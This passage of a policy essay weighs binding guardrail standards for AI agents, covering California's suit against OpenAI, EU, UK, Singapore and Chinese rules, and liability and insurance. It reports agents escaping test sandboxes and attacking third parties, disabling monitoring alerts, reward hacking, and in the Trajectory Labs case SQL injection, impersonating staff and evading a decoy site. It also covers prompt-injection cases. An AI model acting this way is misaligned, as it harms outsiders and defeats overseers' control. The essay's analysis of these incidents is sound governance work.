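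Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the practices cover much more than notifying the federal government. Under them, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting. They should also share near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. He worries that a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn from a candid report what the company knew and when.

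### California's suit against OpenAI

Hoefer's worry became concrete two weeks later, on November 16, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law covers conditions that harm or endanger a considerable number of people at once. California has used nuisance law before in disputes about products, including lead paint. The complaint's first page doesn't cite SB 53, although a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on violations of other statutes.

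The state mainly accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and creating danger. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, but it allegedly broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in an environment with known weaknesses. Bonta therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's own years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

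According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. It may have counted an agent opening one forbidden web page as a single case, and the swarm's break-in at Hugging Face as a single case too. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

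*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The complaint's title also mentions civil penalties. The order to change practices, or "abatement", matters most for guardrails. Abatement means removing the hazard, so a judge who ruled for the state could require specific measures, such as a tighter sandbox or monitoring that can stop a test. These technical requirements would be binding, but they would apply only to OpenAI and would come from a court instead of a legislature.

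OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the complaint contradicts. The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic and AISI also ran tests with misuse filters off and had agents attack real targets. It is a better response to the allegation about removed safeguards than to the one about ignored warnings. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested the state's allegations.

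Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is the published event closest to the deception category in SB 53. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the agents deceived anyone and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### The federal effort against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since issuing an executive order in December 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach and refer them to a task force that could challenge them in court. The order criticizes laws that force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, so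 both are possible targets, but the order singles out only Colorado's law as "onerous."

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration has to win in court, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the states. A challenge to SB 53 wouldn't necessarily affect the suit against OpenAI, because that suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business.

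### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention agents by name, but its definition of an AI system includes systems that act with varying degrees of autonomy. It applies to agents through rules about models and rules about how models are used.

The EU's rules for models took effect on August 2, 2025. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a threshold one tenth as high as California's. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes these duties in more detail. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and consider the tools a model can use when they assess it. They must make a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity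 breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. The code lists possible safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and releasing it gradually, but developers choose which to use. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any record of enforcement therefore covers at most four months.

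The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, come closest to a law on guardrails. Providers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand, override and stop them. They must also guard against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's behavior, which seems to include prompt injection. The Act also identifies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a risk. An agent that rejects job applicants would fall under these rules, but a general mailbox assistant normally wouldn't.

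The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A duty to resist attacks is hard to enforce without an agreed test, and benchmarks for prompt injection have gone out of date within months.

### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain relies mainly on testing by AISI, which examines models by agreement with their developers and cannot itself block a release or require a guardrail. AISI has run many tests, including tests of cheating and of open-weight models. Its influence depends on developers continuing to give it access and on how much a bad result would embarrass them.

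Singapore has the guidance that most directly concerns ordinary businesses. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, give each agent an identity so people can trace its actions, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible step. It also warns about approval fatigue. Developers already use most of these guardrails. No regulator enforces the framework, but companies remain liable under existing law for what their agents do.

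China has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, and regulators have registered hundreds of services under the wider system. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must warn the user, restrict functions or cut off access. It must also keep records and report the case to the authorities. Companies such as Z.ai must therefore carry out a form of account monitoring when they run a model for the Chinese public. This monitoring doesn't cover someone abroad who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on a private machine. The rules predate most agents and contain nothing about confirmations or sandboxes.

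## The arguments for and against binding standards

Almost no government requires specific guardrails, so developers still decide how to protect people from their agents. Critics objected to this almost as soon as OpenAI announced plugins.

### Objections to plugins in 2023

In the weeks after plugins launched, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* raised three objections, one of them about confinement. A prominent proposal for controlling advanced AI was to keep it in a "box" where it could only write text, so that a person would always have to act on the text. Plugins removed that restriction. The Center was right that this gave up a safeguard, but developers can't restore it now without giving up agents altogether. Many products instead require a person to approve each action, and Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests.

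OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse some harmful requests, but the Center also worried that software connecting it to other services would work just as well with a model that lacked this training. Its example was GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. This objection has held up best. An MCP server will work with any model, and criminals now run cheap open-weight models in attack frameworks such as ARTEX. Holding back plugins probably wouldn't have prevented that, though, because those frameworks grew out of authorized security testing, not ChatGPT.

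The last objection was that competition leads companies to set caution aside. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, which let it act in more than 5,000 apps. The Center thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic. But a week is very little time to plan and build such a connection, and Anthropic may already have been working on it, which makes the timing weaker evidence of that pressure.

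### The argument today

A binding standard is a requirement that a government sets or adopts and backs with a penalty. The argument for having one for agents has five premises:

1. Much of the harm falls on people who never chose the agent.
2. Competition rewards companies for releasing agents before the guardrails are ready.
3. Outsiders can't verify what developers claim about their guardrails.
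4. Some developers take much less care than others.
5. A government can write a standard that improves matters.

The first four arguments are reasons to distrust the present arrangement. Even if all four are correct, a binding standard could still be a mistake if nobody knows how to write a good one.

### People who never chose the agent

The victims of several attacks by AI agents could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful developer. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two similar cases. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it.

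The premise is weaker for prompt injection. If a mailbox agent leaks a confidential thread, the main victim is usually the company that chose the agent, and that company can switch to a better one. (The people discussed in the thread can't.)

Critics of regulation can also point out that the damage has been small. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. This is a fair argument against an expensive standard, but the damage was small partly because of luck. Mythos 5, for example, lost access to a security company's database only because its session timed out.

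### Competition

Leaders and staff at frontier AI companies say the competitive pressure is real. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of these companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei (2026) also warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

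These statements are about how fast models improve, not how well a company guards its agents. Anthropic's August post about its own training offers more direct evidence. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. When it later froze changes for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

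But companies under pressure can evidently still slow down. Anthropic's freeze was voluntary, and the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. OpenAI canceled the release of its latest model in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).

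The best objection to this premise is that resistance to prompt injection improved without a mandate. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers hijacked GPT-6 Astra less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have a good commercial reason to make this improvement, since customers suffer when an outsider hijacks their agent and so will buy a model that resists better.

If that explanation is right, companies should make less progress on preventing harm to strangers, and the record is mixed. Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one with extra training in respecting limits. But OpenAI's models got much better at refusing to help with hacking, which mostly protects people who aren't OpenAI's customers. By then the government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the summer's incidents had been in the news for weeks, so this wasn't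 a clean test of what companies do when left alone. Publicity and the threat of government action seem to encourage the same changes a standard would, but neither is reliable.

### Checking what developers claim

Companies currently decide when to tell anyone about an incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government about the Medicare breach, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the three hacked companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

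Voluntary disclosure sometimes works. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October in which the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers, tried an SQL injection, and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they recognized the copy, found the real site's IP address and went back, twice. Both organizations published detailed accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked for one.

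Neely, a consultant, thinks the certainty that the other side would publish disciplined Epoch and Trajectory more than any statute did. He may be right about these two organizations, but the threat of publication works only if the victim notices, and the Philadelphia police didn't notice the false murder tip. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect.

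Singh (2026) writes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. He thinks companies should also be required to respond to what the evaluators find, and that talk of agents "going rogue" hides a company's responsibility for the conditions that made a breach possible.

Amodei likened independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a critical report if its agreement with the company allows this, but it can't fine anyone or stop a release.

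Karpf is right about the penalties, but the comparison with banking supports regulation less well in another respect. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital against a required amount, and nobody has an equivalent number for agents. Attack success rates come closest, but they can rise from 3% to 91% when the tester switches to a stronger attacker.

### Uneven practice and the reach of a national rule

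Developers' safety practices vary. Most developers in the AI Agent Index had published no safety results for their agents, and in Gray Swan's tests the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. It's less clear that a standard would apply to the developers who most need it. US state laws mainly cover the largest companies, including those that already publish the most. But the laws also cover Google, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating score, so they reach at least one developer that seems to need a standard.

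*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that rules should also cover open models and the agent tools people download. Developers had released hundreds of thousands of these tools by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face attack. A reporting rule for frontier developers would not cover the worm or most of the tools.

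Foreign open-weight models are the hardest case for binding standards. California can penalize OpenAI, but it can't do much about a criminal abroad who downloads GLM-5.3, and a company in China can release the next version whatever American law requires. This is a strong objection to the claim that standards for developers would stop misuse.

This objection is much weaker for the other two sources of harm. If a hospital connects GLM-5.3 to its mailbox, its own government could legally require it to restrict what the agent can access, no matter where the model came from. The hospital would also have its own reason to comply, because it doesn't want its agent hijacked. A standard could therefore apply to the agent's operator as well as the model's developer.

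### Whether a government can write a useful standard

Most of the argument for binding standards depends on the premise that there is a technical fix for prompt injection that a government could require. This premise is the hardest to defend, because no complete fix exists. CaMeL comes closest, but it prevents agents from doing many ordinary tasks and doesn't stop every attack. A law that only set a maximum attack success rate would favor filters that throw away nearly everything the agent reads. Against Gray Swan's strongest attacker, every Claude model with published results failed in at least 36 of 40 scenarios, so a rule that allowed no failures would have banned all of them.

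Fixed rules would also become outdated. If Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring agents to withstand AgentDojo's standard attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 would now pass with no added guardrail, although better attacks exist. If it had adopted the restriction in OpenAI's 2023 browser and banned agents from submitting forms, it would have outlawed most of what people now buy agents for. A rule that a person must approve every command, which might have seemed sensible at the time, would have required a check that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

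Legislators are also slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. Even fairly new laws fit this year's events poorly. California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from GovAI, a research institute on AI policy. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta consider OpenAI's duty unclear. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

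Tests by AISI, a government institute, led agents to deceive a stranger and attack real targets. This gives reason to doubt that public officials will be more careful than companies. But officials may still be able to write a sensible rule, since requiring others to seal off their tests is a different job from running a dangerous one. AISI also stopped its tests within an hour of noticing the problem, whereas OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a warning.

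Supporters of regulation reply that a standard could require companies to test their agents, report incidents and limit access without prescribing how. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented the summer's testing failures, and suggests that Congress create an incident-reporting regime. He seems right about Anthropic's tests, where someone had left the internet connection open. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, but a conventional rule that staff must stop a test after a serious alarm might have been enough there too.

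GovAI's brief is more detailed. Its author, Zaheed Kara, wants mandatory reports to include near misses and anything that happens during training, testing or internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and the developer would have to plan repairs that someone then checks. Kara would also try out "safe harbors", which protect a company from some consequences if it reports early and candidly. This would partly answer Hoefer's worry about how others could use a frank report in court, but it may make it harder for a victim to hold the company to account.

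None of these requirements would work everywhere, as the cases in earlier sections show.

| Requirement | Where it would probably help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | The agents' message board, which OpenAI's staff noticed in May | The false murder tip, which Anthropic didn't find for 72 days |
| Publish hijacking tests with repeated attempts | Gemini 3, for which Google gave no absolute attack success rates | EchoLeak, if the test covered only the model and not Copilot's software |
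| Limit access to what the task needs | Comet, where a calendar invitation could lead the agent to local files | A criminal running an open-weight model on a private machine |
| Have a person approve risky actions | A user who reads a draft and notices a strange address | A user who has stopped reading the prompts |

Limits on what a model can access look like the best candidate for a binding rule. They don't depend on which attack is current, an inspector can check them without access to the model, and companies already know how to apply them. But somebody has to decide what access a task needs, which is much harder for a general assistant than for a test environment. A rule for test environments would therefore be easier to write, and it would also interfere with fewer customers.

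### Liability, insurance and customers

Some people who doubt that governments can write good rules would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expected to pay would adopt whatever guardrails were worth their cost, and officials would not have to choose them.

Existing law is poorly suited to attacks by AI agents. The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to show when an agent acts on its own, so companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks. California's suit against OpenAI relies on more general laws and may change this, but a court could take years to decide it. Victims also have to discover the harm and trace it to the right developer before they can sue.

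Insurers could give companies a reason to buy safer agents before standards become binding, by charging less to cover well-sandboxed ones. Neely points to Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers long before governments regulated them, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. A start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to try something similar with agents, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad tool calls, and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

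Insurers have so far been cautious about AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. (Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they see a gap.) Cyber insurers, however, were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

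Cyber insurance policies are still poorly suited to agents. Most assume a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can expose data using access the company deliberately gave it. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, and they worry that one model could cause losses at many organizations at once.

Correlated losses are a serious problem for insurers, as a hypothetical example shows. An insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but many insurers couldn't survive the bad year. An insurer that sensibly excludes the risk no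 longer has a financial reason to require safeguards against it.

Neely's history also gives some support to regulation. He writes that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, later put this private system of testing into law. Mandatory incident reports would complement insurance by giving insurers the data they lack.

As noted in the discussion of competition, customers' demands give developers more reason to protect customers than third parties. A large customer can insist on better protection against prompt injection if developers publish enough information to compare products. It has much less reason to pay extra to keep a developer's test agents from interfering with a third party's server.

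### Where the main parties stand

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules that would require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026) connects the request to unpredictable behavior by autonomous agents. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require third-party safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The company has something to gain from supporting such rules, since it can afford audits more easily than a small competitor can and was under heavy criticism over Hugging Face. But it is unusual for a company to request rules that its recent conduct might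 have broken.

On August 31, Anthropic called for a related but different measure, "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, as soon as possible. Pacing limits how quickly companies make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. It doesn't set a standard for guardrails, so a company could comply and still release a badly protected agent. Anthropic said such pacing needs coordination between government and industry. "Lawful" presumably refers to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Amodei had written in June that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", and in November he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

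Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Anthropic's warning but is suspicious of the company, which was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is a reason not to let Anthropic design the rules, rather than a reason not to have them.

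The Trump administration opposes most binding safety standards for AI. In September, President Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" but said he didn't want to lose America's lead over China, because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). At a summit in China on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). His administration is willing to use binding rules for other purposes, however, and that same month it issued a rule that would require data centers in five countries to get a license before exporting advanced chips.

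The race with China is a serious argument against a pause in training. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to seal their test environments or report break-ins, because those rules would take little time away from research. China also has binding rules for AI services. The argument is strongest against standards that slow down defenders, for example by requiring misuse filters so strict that security teams can't use the best models.

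Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree both with people who want to slow AI down and with people who want to protect existing institutions from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend mainly on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favor a broad set of defenses, and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn against treating the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as one example.

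Fixing known security flaws is a good answer to the problem of open-weight models, because it better protects a hospital against all attackers, whichever model they use. But it doesn't settle whether standards should be binding. Organizations have put off basic security work for years when nothing required them to do it, and a law requiring hospitals to install security fixes promptly would also be a binding standard.
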